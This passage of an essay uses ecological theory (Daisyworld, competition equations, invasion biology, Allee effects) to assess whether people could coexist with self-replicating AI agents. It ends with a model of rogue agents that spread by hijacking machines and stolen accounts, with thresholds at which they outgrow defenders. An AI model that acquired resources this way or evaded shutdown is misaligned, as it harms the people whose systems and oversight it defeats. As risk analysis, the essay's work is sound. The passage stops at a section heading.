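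Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model of an imaginary planet under a slowly brightening sun. It works as follows:

1. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight that reaches them, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%. A black patch is therefore always 10°C warmer than a white one.
2. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing below 5°C or above 40°C.
3. Under a dim sun only the black patches are warm enough. Black daisies spread, absorb more light and warm the planet.
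4. As the sun brightens, the black patches become too hot and white daisies take over ground from them. The planet reflects more light and stays cool.

If a kind of daisy covers a fraction *a* of the planet, its cover changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a(x\beta - \gamma)$$

where *x* is the fraction of ground still bare, *β* is the growth rate at that daisy's own temperature and *γ* is the death rate, set at 0.3. When both kinds hold steady, *xβ* must equal 0.3 for each of them, so both must have the same growth rate. Since growth falls off equally on either side of 22.5°C, the black patches must be at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C. That fixes *β* at 0.92 and the bare ground at about a third of the planet, however bright the sun is.

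Both kinds of daisy survive while the sun brightens by a little over 80%. Over that range, a lifeless planet would warm from about 5°C to 50°C, but Daisyworld cools slightly, from about 26°C to 19°C, even though each daisy only grows where it can. The regulation fails after a further 15% or so of brightening, when the last white daisies die and the temperature jumps from about 31°C to above 60°C.

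The Earth scientist James Kirchner began publishing objections in 1989. He pointed out that "Gaia" covered several different claims. Life does affect its environment, which nobody had denied, but the claim that it controls the environment for its own benefit was either untestable or false. Daisyworld regulates its temperature because its designers made the trait that helps a daisy also push the climate in the direction daisies need. Natural selection favours traits that help the organism carrying them, but the side effects of those traits may just as easily make the environment worse. Kirchner also cited ice cores, which show less carbon dioxide and methane in the air during ice ages and more during warm periods. Those gases amplified the swings in temperature, whereas a regulator should have damped them.

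In 1998 David Robertson and Joe Robinson let the model's daisies evolve to prefer whatever temperature they were living at, and the regulation disappeared. Lovelock and Timothy Lenton replied in 2000 that real organisms cannot adapt to just any temperature, and that regulation returns once the model limits how far daisies can adapt. Gaia also faced the problem that planets do not reproduce, so natural selection in its usual form cannot explain why one would regulate itself. Ford Doolittle, one of Gaia's early critics, later suggested that planets whose life happens to steady the climate would stay inhabited longer, so observers should expect to find themselves on one. This would explain why the climate was stable in the past, but it gives no reason to expect it to remain so.

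Simberloff writes that scientists have almost universally rejected Gaia. That may be a little strong, since Lenton and others still work on it, but there is little evidence for active regulation at smaller scales either. In *Regulation in ecological systems*, Leite, de Carvalho and colleagues (2025) looked for a specialised part of an ecosystem that responds to a disturbance by changing how the rest works, as hormones do in controlling blood sugar. They went through 14 reviews and two textbooks and found no study that proposed one. What ecologists call regulation was either something individual organisms do or the combined effect of many feedbacks. The Earth does have one well-supported climate feedback, in which warmth speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. But it takes hundreds of thousands of years, too slow to respond to a population that doubles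 every month.

### Lovelock's cool machines

Lovelock returned to the subject in *Novacene* (2019). He expected artificial beings, which he called cyborgs, to arise from AI and to think perhaps 10,000 times faster than people. He thought they would regard us much as we regard plants. Yet he did not expect them to destroy us, because they would live on the same planet under the same brightening sun. He put the upper temperature limit for both organic and electronic life on Earth at close to 50°C, so he thought the cyborgs would want to keep the planet cool. Since forests, plankton and other living things already help to cool it, the cyborgs would have a reason to preserve Gaia, including people.

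Even if Gaia is real and the machines maintain it, this does not protect people in particular. In the Daisyworld model, the planet's average temperature stays comfortable as its sun brightens, and daisies always cover two-thirds of the ground. But the black daisies' share of the ground falls from two-thirds to nothing, and the climate holds steady because white daisies replace them.

The Earth's history is similar. Life has persisted for more than three billion years, but nearly every species that ever lived has gone extinct. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria added so much oxygen to the air that they poisoned many of the organisms that had lived without it and made room for those that could breathe it. Even if this was regulation, it did not protect the organisms alive at the time.

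Lovelock argues that machines would have a motive to keep the Earth below about 50°C, but in many climates below that limit, data centres could run and wheat harvests would fail. His argument also assumes that living things remain the most efficient way to cool the planet. Machines able to put mirrors in orbit or reflective particles in the upper air might not need forests, and even if they did, they would not obviously need farmers. The shared interest is real, but it covers only temperature, not land, electricity or the other things people need.

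### How often species coexist

The argument from bees, jellyfish and plankton is that only a very small share of relations between species are catastrophic, and that there is no reason to expect AI to be different. The argument doesn't depend on the planet regulating itself, but its proponents' choice of what to count is a problem.

Suppose that 100 pairs of species meet, and in 40 of them one species eliminates the other. A naturalist who arrives a thousand years later finds 60 pairs living side by side and no failures, so the risk at first contact looks like zero when it was 40%. Statisticians call this mistake survivorship bias. Simberloff quotes the biologists Paul Ehrlich and Charles Birch, who in 1967 ridiculed a version of it, the argument that nature is balanced because the numbers of species *still extant* have never fallen to zero.

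A list of the species that live alongside humans today includes bees, jellyfish and plankton, but it leaves out those most likely to have competed with us closely. The Neanderthals and Denisovans lived more like us than any living animal does, and they disappeared after modern humans spread into their lands. Researchers dispute how much our ancestors had to do with it, and some Neanderthal and Denisovan genes survive in us through interbreeding.

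Most pairs on the list also never had much to compete over. People and plankton, for example, eat different things and live in different places. Adding more such pairs, like camels and deep-sea worms, would raise the share of peaceful relations without making it a better guide to what happens when two populations need the same thing.

Even an accurate percentage for pairs can understate the risk to a resident species, because the resident has to survive every newcomer. If it had an independent 99% chance of surviving each of 100 arrivals, its chance of surviving them all would be only 37%. People might face many kinds of AI agent, built by different companies and altered by whoever gets hold of them. Their behaviour would not be independent, so the 37% figure would not apply, but a low risk from each kind could still add up.

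The proponents could drop the percentage and keep the mechanisms, since avoidance and trade can take less effort and risk than fighting, even if we can study only the pairs of species that survived. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes it easier to catch rodents. AI agents could also negotiate, and people could offer them terms. This is a good defence, and it makes the claim that extermination is inevitable look as careless as the claim that peace is. But it depends on the conditions under which species coexist, rather than on how often they do. Geladas eat grass, which wolves do not, and they are more useful to the wolves alive. An AI agent that wanted the electricity or land that people depend on would have neither reason for restraint.

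Introduced species are better cases for studying a new arrival. The most informative are those that became established and used the same resources as a resident species, such as a squirrel released into woods where another squirrel species already lived.

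## When two users of the same resources can coexist

In the example of 100 people and 200 agents, each agent used as much of the shared supply as a person did, and the people disappeared. Most competitors overlap less in the resources they use. Starlings compete with woodpeckers for nest holes but not much for food, so another pair of starlings harms the woodpeckers less than another pair of woodpeckers would. Ecologists have worked out how far two populations can overlap before one eliminates the other, and have tested the answer on bacteria, flies and invading plants.

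### The competition equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, two founders of mathematical ecology, separately extended the logistic equation to populations that compete. For *N*₁ residents and *N*₂ newcomers, the equations are:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1N_1\left(1-\frac{N_1+a_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2N_2\left(1-\frac{N_2+a_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right)$$

The new terms, *a*₁₂ and *a*₂₁, are the competition coefficients. The coefficient *a*₁₂ measures how much one newcomer slows the residents' growth, compared with one more resident. If it is 0.5, two newcomers slow that growth as much as one more resident would. Likewise, *a*₂₁ measures how much one resident slows the newcomers' growth, compared with one more newcomer. In the example of people and agents, both coefficients were 1.

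The two coefficients can be very different. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Georgii Gause described growing two single-celled animals, *Paramecium* and *Stylonychia*, together. Each *Stylonychia* took up the room of 5.5 *Paramecium*, while each *Paramecium* took up the room of only 0.12 *Stylonychia*.

The coefficients also depend on conditions. Gause grew two yeasts that both stop multiplying when the alcohol they excrete becomes too concentrated. In poorly aired test tubes, the yeast *Schizosaccharomyces* held back *Saccharomyces* about three times as much as an equal volume of *Saccharomyces* did. With more oxygen, the figure dropped to 1.25, which matched the ratio of the two species' alcohol production. Under those conditions, Gause could use measurements of each yeast on its own to calculate how a mixture would grow.

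Gause then tested whether one species would keep displacing another after the two had filled the available space. He used *Paramecium* and kept the food supply fixed. The populations of three species each levelled off when grown alone. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia* but survived alongside *P. bursaria*. *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, Macmillan's textbook summary of the experiments, points to a difference in diet, since *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly floating bacteria, whereas *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast.

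*P. caudatum* lost the competition with *P. aurelia*. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) reported in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but was less resistant to waste products.

These experiments popularised the principle of competitive exclusion, that two species with the same needs cannot coexist indefinitely. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) describes a later generalisation. In a large class of models, the number of species that coexist at a stable equilibrium cannot exceed the number of separate factors that limit them, such as foods, predators or types of place. The theorist who proved this warned that identifying the factors in a real ecosystem would be extremely difficult.

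### Tilman's resource rule

The competition equations describe how strongly populations hold each other back, but not the mechanism. The ecologist David Tilman supplied one for populations that share a single limiting resource. Each population has a break-even level, the amount of the resource at which its births equal its deaths. According to Tilman's rule, the population with the lowest break-even level outcompetes the others.

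Suppose that a resident alga's births match its deaths when a pond contains 10 units of phosphate, and a newcomer's births match its deaths at 6. Left alone, the resident multiplies until it has drawn the phosphate down to 10. That is more than the newcomer needs, so the newcomer multiplies and draws the phosphate down further. Below 10, the resident dies faster than it reproduces, and it keeps declining until it is gone and the phosphate has fallen to 6. The outcome doesn't depend on which alga arrived first or on how fast the resident could grow if phosphate were plentiful. The newcomer doesn't have to attack the resident or even touch it.

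With two limiting resources, both species can survive if each has the lower break-even level for a different resource and uses relatively more of the resource that limits it most. Tilman grew two freshwater algae together in 76 long-running experiments. One species won when both were short of phosphate, the other won when both were short of silicate, and the two persisted together when each was short of a different nutrient. In another experiment, an alga that could live on less silicate was able to invade an established culture of one that needed more, but the reverse invasion failed.

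An AI agent that pays for its own compute must earn at least what that compute costs. If computing becomes cheaper, that minimum falls, while a person's need for food and housing stays much the same. For work that either could do, the rule would favour the agent once the going rate fell below what a person can live on. People who had property, public support or other work could still support themselves, because that job would not be their only limiting resource.

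### Growing when rare

The ecologist Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, separates two ways in which competitors can be similar. Niche overlap, written *ρ*, measures how far the same things limit both populations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for entirely. Competitive ability, written *f*, measures how well a population does on average in the place where the two compete. In Chesson's main model it depends on how much of its resources a species can harvest, how much it needs just to maintain itself, and how sensitive its growth is to a shortage. The two populations coexist if

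$$\rho < \frac{f_1}{f_2} < \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The less two populations overlap in the resources they use, the more they can differ in competitive ability and still coexist. At an overlap of 0.5, one population can be up to twice as able as the other. At 0.9, it can be only about 11% more able. At an overlap of 1, any difference in ability eliminates the weaker population. If the two are exactly equal, nothing helps the rarer one recover, so their relative numbers drift by chance until one is gone.

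The condition comes from a simple test, that each population must be able to grow when it is rare and the other is at its full size. If it can, then a few bad years will not finish it off, because it recovers from low numbers. For the competition equations the test works as follows:

1. Put a few newcomers among *K*₁ residents. Each resident takes up the room of *a*₂₁ newcomers, so the newcomers increase only if *K*₂ is greater than *a*₂₁*K*₁.
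2. Put a few residents among *K*₂ newcomers. By the same reasoning, the residents increase only if *K*₁ is greater than *a*₁₂*K*₂.
3. Together, these requirements mean that *K*₁/*K*₂ must be greater than *a*₁₂ and less than 1/*a*₂₁.
4. Multiply all three quantities by √(*a*₂₁/*a*₁₂). The result is Chesson's condition, with *ρ* equal to √(*a*₁₂*a*₂₁) and *f*₁/*f*₂ equal to (*K*₁/*K*₂)√(*a*₂₁/*a*₁₂).

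If only one population can grow when rare, it excludes the other. If neither can, whichever is already abundant keeps the other out.

### How much a surviving resident can lose

Suppose that a resident has a capacity of 100 and a newcomer has a capacity of 150. If the two competition coefficients are equal, the overlap is the same as the coefficient, and the ratio of abilities is 100/150, or about 0.67. The resident's final number is then

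$$N_1 = \frac{K_1-\rho K_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

as long as this is above zero. Swapping *K*₁ and *K*₂ gives the newcomer's number.

| Niche overlap | Residents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 73 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 141 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 147 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 150 |

At an overlap of 0.5, both populations pass the test. A few residents among 150 newcomers would still increase, at a quarter of their full rate. Ecologists would call this stable coexistence, even though the resident population has fallen by two-thirds, from 100 to 33. If 100 stood for the roughly eight billion people now alive, 33 would be about 2.7 billion. Because the equilibrium is stable, crowding would push the resident back down to 33 if some lucky event raised its number to 50. At an overlap of 0.9, a few residents among 150 newcomers would decline, and the newcomer would exclude them.

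As the overlap rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the resident population falls from a third of its original size to zero, so a modest error in estimating the overlap could change a forecast of survival to one of extinction.

A rise in the newcomer's capacity has the same effect as a rise in overlap. With the overlap fixed at 0.5, the resident population falls to 13 if the newcomer's capacity increases from 150 to 180, and to zero if it reaches 200. This is a serious problem if coexistence with AI agents depends on their numbers staying within a particular limit, because some populations raise their own capacity, as in Cohen's model. People could live beside a growing population of agents for years and then be displaced, even if the agents' goals and the resources they use never changed.

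### Tests on invaders

*Plant invasions and the niche* (MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine, 2009) uses Chesson's condition to explain why some introduced plants do much more harm than others. An introduced plant can establish itself by using resources the residents leave unused, even if it is the weaker competitor, or by being better at getting the resources they need. Only the better competitor is likely to become dominant, and it does the most damage when it uses mostly the same resources as the residents.

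An invader that gets one resource from a different source may still harm the residents, because plants compete for several resources. Some invaders get nitrogen from the air, which most of their neighbours cannot do. That should let them coexist with the residents, but the extra nitrogen helps them grow tall and shade the residents out. Similarly, AI agents with their own power stations would not compete with people for electricity from the grid, but their own supply could help them compete for land or work.

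MacDougall and his co-authors suspected that most established newcomers overlap little enough with the residents for the residents to survive, since most newcomers remain scarce and have little effect. They also cite an experiment with Californian grasses in which native and introduced species each increased in plots full of the other, so both groups passed the test. This is good evidence that those grasses can coexist, but the broader suggestion relied on the outcomes of past invasions rather than on measurements of overlap.

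Such measurements are easier to make with laboratory bacteria. In *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2018) paired three invading species with eight native species from a pond in Atlanta. They measured how much each species' growth slowed when it entered a full-grown culture of the other. If a native slowed by 80% and the invader by 20%, for example, their overlap would be √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4, and the invader would be √(0.8/0.2), or 2, times as strong a competitor. The team then added invaders to 324 small cultures that contained one or two native species.

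One invader established itself in all 108 of its cultures, another in 94 and the third in 37. Niche differences best predicted whether an invader established itself and how numerous it became, while competitive ability best predicted how much it changed the native community. These results support the theory's main distinction, though the team followed the cultures for only two days after the invasion.

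Competition between plants in the field is harder to predict, because the same trait can affect both how much two species' resource use overlaps and how well each competes. *Phenology as a niche mechanism of community resistance to invasion* (Godoy and Levine, 2011) describes an experiment that combined three native plant communities from California with three invaders that flowered at different times. In the preliminary results, invaders and natives that grew at different times of year mostly seemed able to coexist. When the timing matched, invaders eventually eliminated some natives in the early and middle communities, but the late community resisted.

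The finished study, published in 2014, found that a difference in timing reduced overlap but had a stronger effect on competitive ability. The later-growing species could outcompete the earlier one, whether it was the invader or the native. A later experiment with another introduced plant found the opposite, with early-flowering forms more likely to outcompete native species. A difference therefore protects a resident only if it does not also give the newcomer a large advantage.

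Variation within a population can also affect whether it coexists with a competitor. In *Effects of intraspecific variation in a native species' phenology on its coexistence*, Godoy, González-Muñoz and Hart studied a native plant whose members varied in their seasonal timing. Their model predicted that this variation would let the plant coexist with one of two introduced competitors, where one species would otherwise exclude the other, but the data did not rule out other outcomes.

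These studies mostly estimate what would happen in the long run. Terry (2024), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, compared the theory's predictions with observed extinctions. He bred a highland fruit fly in 240 small populations and added to half of them a lowland competitor that prefers warmth. The average temperature rose with each 12-day generation. Under steady warming, the theory predicted that the lowland species would exclude the highland one in about generation eight, but the highland flies disappeared after an average of about six generations. Under more variable warming, the prediction was 6.6 generations and the result was 5.8.

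The theory was roughly right on average but poor at forecasting individual populations, some of which died out after three generations while others lasted nine or more. Under steady warming, coexistence was still the most likely outcome in the model when the average population had already died out. Terry regarded this as close to a best case, since he had only two species and a complete count of every population. He also built and tested the model on the same experiment, although building it without the flies in the main test gave similar predictions with more uncertainty.

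Predictions of which species will invade a community can be more accurate than predictions of when a species will disappear. *Environmentally mediated interactions predict community assembly and invasion success* (2026) simulated invasions using measurements of how gut bacteria affect one another. The fast-growing *E. coli* could invade only 24% of the stable communities that lacked it, because other species strongly inhibited it, while the slower-growing *Bacteroides ovatus* could invade 98%. In tests with 13 real communities, the method correctly predicted every invasion that occurred. How fast AI agents copy themselves could also be a poor guide to how far they would displace people.

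Prediction is harder when several newcomers arrive at once. *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community for use in experimental evolution* (2024) found that five species of bacteria could grow when rare in 71 of 75 combinations. But *Estimates of microbial community stability using relative invader growth rates are robust* (2025) found that a species' growth when it invaded alone only weakly predicted its growth when others invaded too. Studying each kind of AI agent separately could mislead in the same way.

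Resident species can also resist invaders better by helping each other. Physics World's *Can native superorganisms keep invasive species at bay?* describes a model in which two native species each produce something the other needs. An invader fitter than either native can still fail, because it has to compete with the pair as a unit. With other model settings, the invader eliminates both natives, or all three species coexist.

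Clark and colleagues point out that species in a community with many species may not coexist even if each can grow when rare. They also found that no one had yet done a meta-analysis of coexistence across different kinds of ecosystem, so there is no general success rate for the theory. The experiments support using the theory to identify what would help or harm a resident more than they support using it to calculate a safe amount of overlap.

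### Good years, bad years and refuges

Changing conditions can also let two species coexist on a single resource, if the species do well at different times and can keep some of their gains through bad periods. Ecologists call this the storage effect. Long-lived adults, dormant seeds and stores of food can provide the storage.

Suppose that two kinds of fish hold territories on a reef. A tenth of the adults die each year, and the young compete for the empty places. The first species leaves three times as many young per adult as the second in odd years, and a third as many in even years. If the first species is rare, its numbers change as follows:

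- In a good year, 90% of its adults survive and its young add 30%, so it grows by 20%.
- In a bad year, 90% survive and its young add only about 3%, so it shrinks by about 7%.

The rare species gains 12% over the two years, and the second species would gain as much if it were the rare one. If all the adults died every year, the good year would triple the rare species' numbers and the bad year would cut them back to where they started. The rare species can recover because some of its adults survive the bad years.

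Storage can offset only a limited disadvantage. If the second species' young were 50% more successful in every year, the first species could still recover, but only by about 1% every two years. If they were twice as successful, the first species would decline. People's savings and long lives would produce a storage effect only if some periods favoured people over agents. Even then, agents' saved weights might be a better store.

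Variable conditions do not help every species. Without a competitor, Terry's highland flies survived an average of 7.6 generations under steady warming but only 5.6 under variable warming. *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (Hu, Barbier and colleagues, 2025) found that bacterial communities whose populations fluctuated had more species than stable ones but were also easier to invade.

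A resident can also survive in a refuge, a place where the newcomer does badly. If a fifth of a region is closed to the newcomer, a resident that once numbered 100 could keep about 20 there even after losing everywhere else. The two would then coexist in the region as a whole, although the newcomer had excluded the resident from most of it. Refuges can also help newcomers survive. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* (2020) reports that a native plant excludes an introduced relative where they compete directly, yet both live in the same remnants of oak savanna. Differences between patches may explain this.

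Testing whether a species can grow when rare can also be misleading when populations move between places. *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models* (2026) shows mathematically that two species can coexist stably even if one of them could not grow from very low numbers. Whether they coexist depends on the populations' starting state. A resident species that could not grow when rare could live beside a newcomer for a long time, but it would not recover if a disaster made it rare.

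## Why most introductions fail, and how a failing population can take off

Newcomers are also at risk when they are rare, and almost all arrive in small numbers. Many die out, and Achiam expects the first rogue AIs to do the same. Such a failure is reassuring if the population would have shrunk at any size, because a larger one like it should fail too. But a population that shrank only because it was small might have grown if it had been larger.

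### How often newcomers succeed

The best-known estimate is the "tens rule", which the British ecologist Mark Williamson and his colleagues developed in the 1980s and 1990s. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) states it as three steps: about 10% of transported species get loose in the wild, about 10% of those become established, and about 10% of the established species become invasive. By this rule, about one in a thousand transported species becomes invasive. Williamson accepted anything from 5% to 20% at each step as consistent with the rule.

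The rule had a narrow basis. According to NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from a climate research centre in the northeastern United States, it came from small samples of species in a few parts of Great Britain and Australia. Jeschke and colleagues compared it with 74 published tests and found that only 28% gave a figure within Williamson's range. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, later analysed 102 tests and found no support for it. The average success rate at each step was about 25% for plants and invertebrates and about 50% for vertebrates. Taking two steps together, from introduced to established and from established to invasive, gives these rough totals:

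| | Success at each step | Introduced species that become invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Plants and invertebrates | 25% | 1 in 16 |
| Vertebrates | 50% | 1 in 4 |

The figure for vertebrates matches an earlier result in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005), which found a success rate of about 50% at each step among species that people had moved between the two continents. People had moved only about 5% of the native vertebrates, so most species had failed to invade because nobody had introduced them. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that both mammals and birds succeed much more often worldwide than the tens rule predicts.

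The share of established plants that become invasive also depends on the place. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. On average, 17–25% of established species became invasive, but the rate was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some mainlands. In these figures, a species counts as invasive only if it causes harm.

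All these percentages count species, not attempts, so a species that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth counts as a success. If each release had an independent 10% chance, ten releases would produce at least one success 65% of the time. Failed releases also tend to leave fewer records than successful ones, which probably inflates the rates. Most individual introductions may therefore fail, even among vertebrates. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, and a handful of early failures would be weak evidence about what happens after hundreds of attempts.

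### The number and frequency of arrivals

Introduced species are more likely to establish when people release many individuals. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* cites an establishment rate of 61% for organisms introduced to control weeds, and attributes it partly to the large numbers released.

Biologists call the number of individuals that arrive "propagule pressure" or, more plainly, arrival pressure. It rises when more individuals arrive at once or arrive more often. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies and found that higher arrival pressure improved the chance of establishment, though the effect seemed weaker in plants than in animals. They found this pattern in everything from small field experiments to worldwide surveys, although some biologists had suspected that it came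 mainly from a few much-studied sets of releases, such as those of birds in New Zealand.

In the eleven experimental studies that supplied raw data, a tenfold increase in founders raised the odds of establishment about elevenfold. For example, if ten founders had a 20% chance of success, a hundred would have about a 74% chance. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 individuals, although groups of fewer than ten sometimes did well.

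Luck accounts for part of this effect. If AI agents were each 50% more likely, at any moment, to set up a copy than to stop running, a large population of them would grow steadily. But a single founder might stop before making any copies, or its first few copies might all stop. The chance that its line would eventually die out is two in three. With ten founders whose fates are independent, the chance that all ten lines would die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

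Founders that arrive together often face the same risks, though. If all ten agents ran on one hijacked server, its owner could stop them by switching it off. Ten agents on ten servers, or ten that arrived in different months, would be harder to eliminate. Cassey and colleagues found no clear difference between the benefit of larger arrivals and that of more frequent ones.

Repeated arrivals can also maintain a population that could not maintain itself. Suppose a fifth of the agents in a population stop running each month and none make copies, but people launch 100 new ones a month. The population levels off at 500, where 100 agents stop and 100 start every month. This equilibrium is stable, but the agents are not established, because if the launches ended, only about 34 agents would be left after a year.

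Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025), in *The spread of non‐native species*, call populations of this kind "sinks", which depend on a steady inflow from elsewhere. Pearson (2024), in the US Forest Service overview *Biological Invasions*, explains that when a species depends on new arrivals, people can control it by stopping the supply and letting competition from resident species suppress it. A species that can grow from low numbers without help is harder to control. Agents that people launch for profit could therefore be very numerous without being self-sustaining. In that case, the way to reduce their numbers would be to stop people from launching them.

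### Lags before spread

Even an established newcomer may stay in a small area for decades. In *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, Robeck, Essl and colleagues used dated plant specimens to reconstruct 5,711 cases of a species establishing itself in a region. About 35% had a lag before rapid spread, lasting 40 years on average. The longest lag was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in the United Kingdom, first recorded there in 1613.

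Robeck and colleagues think earlier researchers overestimated how common lags are, probably because many of them analysed running totals of records. Ordinary growth can also look like a lag. If ten plants double in number every five years, there are 160 after 20 years and more than 10,000 after 50. Their growth rate never changes, but people are much more likely to notice the later increase. Pearson suggests this may be the most important cause of apparent lags.

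In other cases the growth rate does change. A species may need time to adapt, or it may start in a poor location and reach a better one by chance. Changes in climate, farming or the frequency of fires can also make a region more suitable. Robeck and colleagues compared the climates where plants grew during and after their lags, and found a difference for 98% of the species they could test. This fits the idea that many started in marginal places, but uneven specimen collection could have contributed to the result. Location clearly mattered, since 58% of the species established in more than one region had a lag in some regions and none in others.

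Lags also mean that new invasions would continue even if new introductions stopped, because some of the species already present would begin to spread later. Biologists call this problem "invasion debt". Similarly, a few rogue AI agents might survive for years without spreading because compute was expensive or they could not get paid without a human identity, and then multiply when one of those obstacles disappeared.

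### Allee effects

Being in a small group can itself be a disadvantage. The ecologist Warder Clyde Allee and his colleague Bowen reported in 1932 that goldfish in water containing toxic silver lived longer in a group than alone. Animals in sparse populations may also have trouble finding mates, getting food or avoiding predators. Biologists use the term "Allee effect" for cases where growth per member rises as a small population gets larger.

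If the effect is weak, a small population grows slowly but still grows. If it is strong, the population shrinks whenever it is below some minimum size. One way to represent this is to multiply the logistic equation by an extra term, as *Hidden Allee effect in photosynthetic organisms* does with a similar equation. With *T* as the minimum size, the result is:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)\left(\frac{N-T}{K}\right)$$

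Suppose the carrying capacity *K* is 1,000 and the minimum size *T* is 100. The population then has three equilibria, at 0, 100 and 1,000. At 99 the last term is slightly negative, so the population shrinks further below the minimum and eventually dies out. At 101 the term is slightly positive, so the population grows and eventually reaches 1,000. The minimum size is therefore an unstable equilibrium.

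The other two equilibria, 0 and 1,000, are both stable. Predicting that this population will settle into equilibrium would be correct, but it would leave open whether the population will die out or increase tenfold.

A simulated population can need a minimum size to survive even if nobody programs one in. In *ASCENT*, a 2026 computer simulation of animals on the island of Príncipe, populations that started below about 300 died out, while larger ones recovered and levelled off near the carrying capacity. The threshold arose from how individuals found mates, where they lived and how crowding affected their survival.

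Minimum population sizes are difficult to observe in nature because sparse animals are hard to find. One of the best-studied cases is the spongy moth, which has been spreading through North America since people introduced it near Boston in 1869. Females of the European form cannot fly, and adults live only a few days. Males find females by scent, and their success falls quickly with distance, so many females in sparse populations never mate.

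Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, studied the insect now called the spongy moth. They used trap catches from 1996 to 2008 along the edge of its range to record which isolated colonies were still there a year later. In all 12 pairs of consecutive years, colonies that covered a larger area were more likely to persist, and in ten of them denser colonies were too. In most places where the traps caught moths, a colony needed to cover between one and 100 square kilometres to have an even chance of lasting another year.

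Area matters because moths at the edge of a colony scatter into empty woods, where they are unlikely to find mates. A small colony is nearly all edge, so it can lose moths faster than its centre produces them. A colony with enough moths to grow can therefore still die out because its moths are too spread out.

Mating difficulties may also prolong some lags. Among plants with lags of more than a century, Robeck and colleagues found that only 18% mainly fertilised themselves. Microbes that reproduce by dividing need no mates, and *Hidden Allee effect in photosynthetic organisms* notes that researchers have rarely observed minimum population sizes among them. AI agents would not need mates either, so an Allee effect among them would have to arise in some other way, perhaps because they worked together or because a large group overwhelmed its opponents. A security team that could shut down ten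 agents a day would eliminate a population of ten in one day, but only 1% of a population of a thousand.

### A model of take-off among AI agents

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (October 2026) present a model based on cooperation. They define a member of an AI population as a running system that can help add others. Agents could add a member by running a model on a stolen account or a hijacked machine, or by recruiting an agent that was already running, as in the Hugging Face incident.

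The agents make repeated attempts to obtain the resources for new members. The outcome depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds and on two other quantities:

- *a* is the average number of agents added per existing member after a success.
- *m* is the share of agents lost during each round of attempts, for example because someone detects them or their money runs out.

First suppose that each agent works alone and succeeds with probability *q*. In each round the population gains *aqN* agents on average and loses *mN*, so it grows only if *q* is greater than *m*/*a*. If *a* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.2, the success rate must be above 40%. With a success rate of 10%, a group of 100 agents would gain five and lose 20, and a group of 1,000 would gain 50 and lose 200. Whether the population grows doesn't depend on how many agents it starts with.

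Now suppose that all the agents work on one joint attempt, with a chance of success *p*(*N*) that depends on their number. The average change in one round is

$$\Delta N = N\left[a\,p(N)-m\right]$$

The population now grows once *p*(*N*) exceeds *m*/*a*. Agents that could never increase alone may increase as a large group, even if no individual agent becomes more capable.

To work out how *p*(*N*) might rise, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through branching options. If every step offers two options, looking one step further ahead takes about twice as much work. Twice as many agents can do that work in the same time, provided they divide the options among themselves and share what they find. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that looking one step further solves a fixed fraction of the cases still unsolved. Each doubling of the population therefore reduces the chance of failure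 by the same proportion.

For an illustration with invented numbers, let a single agent succeed 10% of the time and let each doubling of the group reduce the chance of failure by about 7%. The formula is then

$$p(N)=1-0.9\times N^{-0.1}$$

If *a* stays at 0.5 and *m* at 0.2, *m*/*a* is still 0.4. The threshold is the size at which 0.9 × *N*^(−0.1) equals 0.6, so *N*^0.1 is 1.5 and *N* is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 agents.

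| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −15% |
| 10 | 29% | −6% |
| 58 | 40% | 0 |
| 100 | 43% | +2% |
| 1,000 | 55% | +7% |
| 10,000 | 64% | +12% |

These are averages, and chance could move a population across the threshold in either direction. A population of 50 agents would grow to 65 if its attempt succeeded, because it would gain 25 members and lose ten. If the attempt failed, it would fall to 40.

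The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. If a single agent succeeded 20% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would drop from 58 to 18. If defenders raised the share of agents lost in each round from 20% to 25%, the threshold would rise to about 357. If each round's losses equalled or exceeded the number of agents that a successful attempt could add, no population would grow, however large it was.

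### How far the model can be trusted

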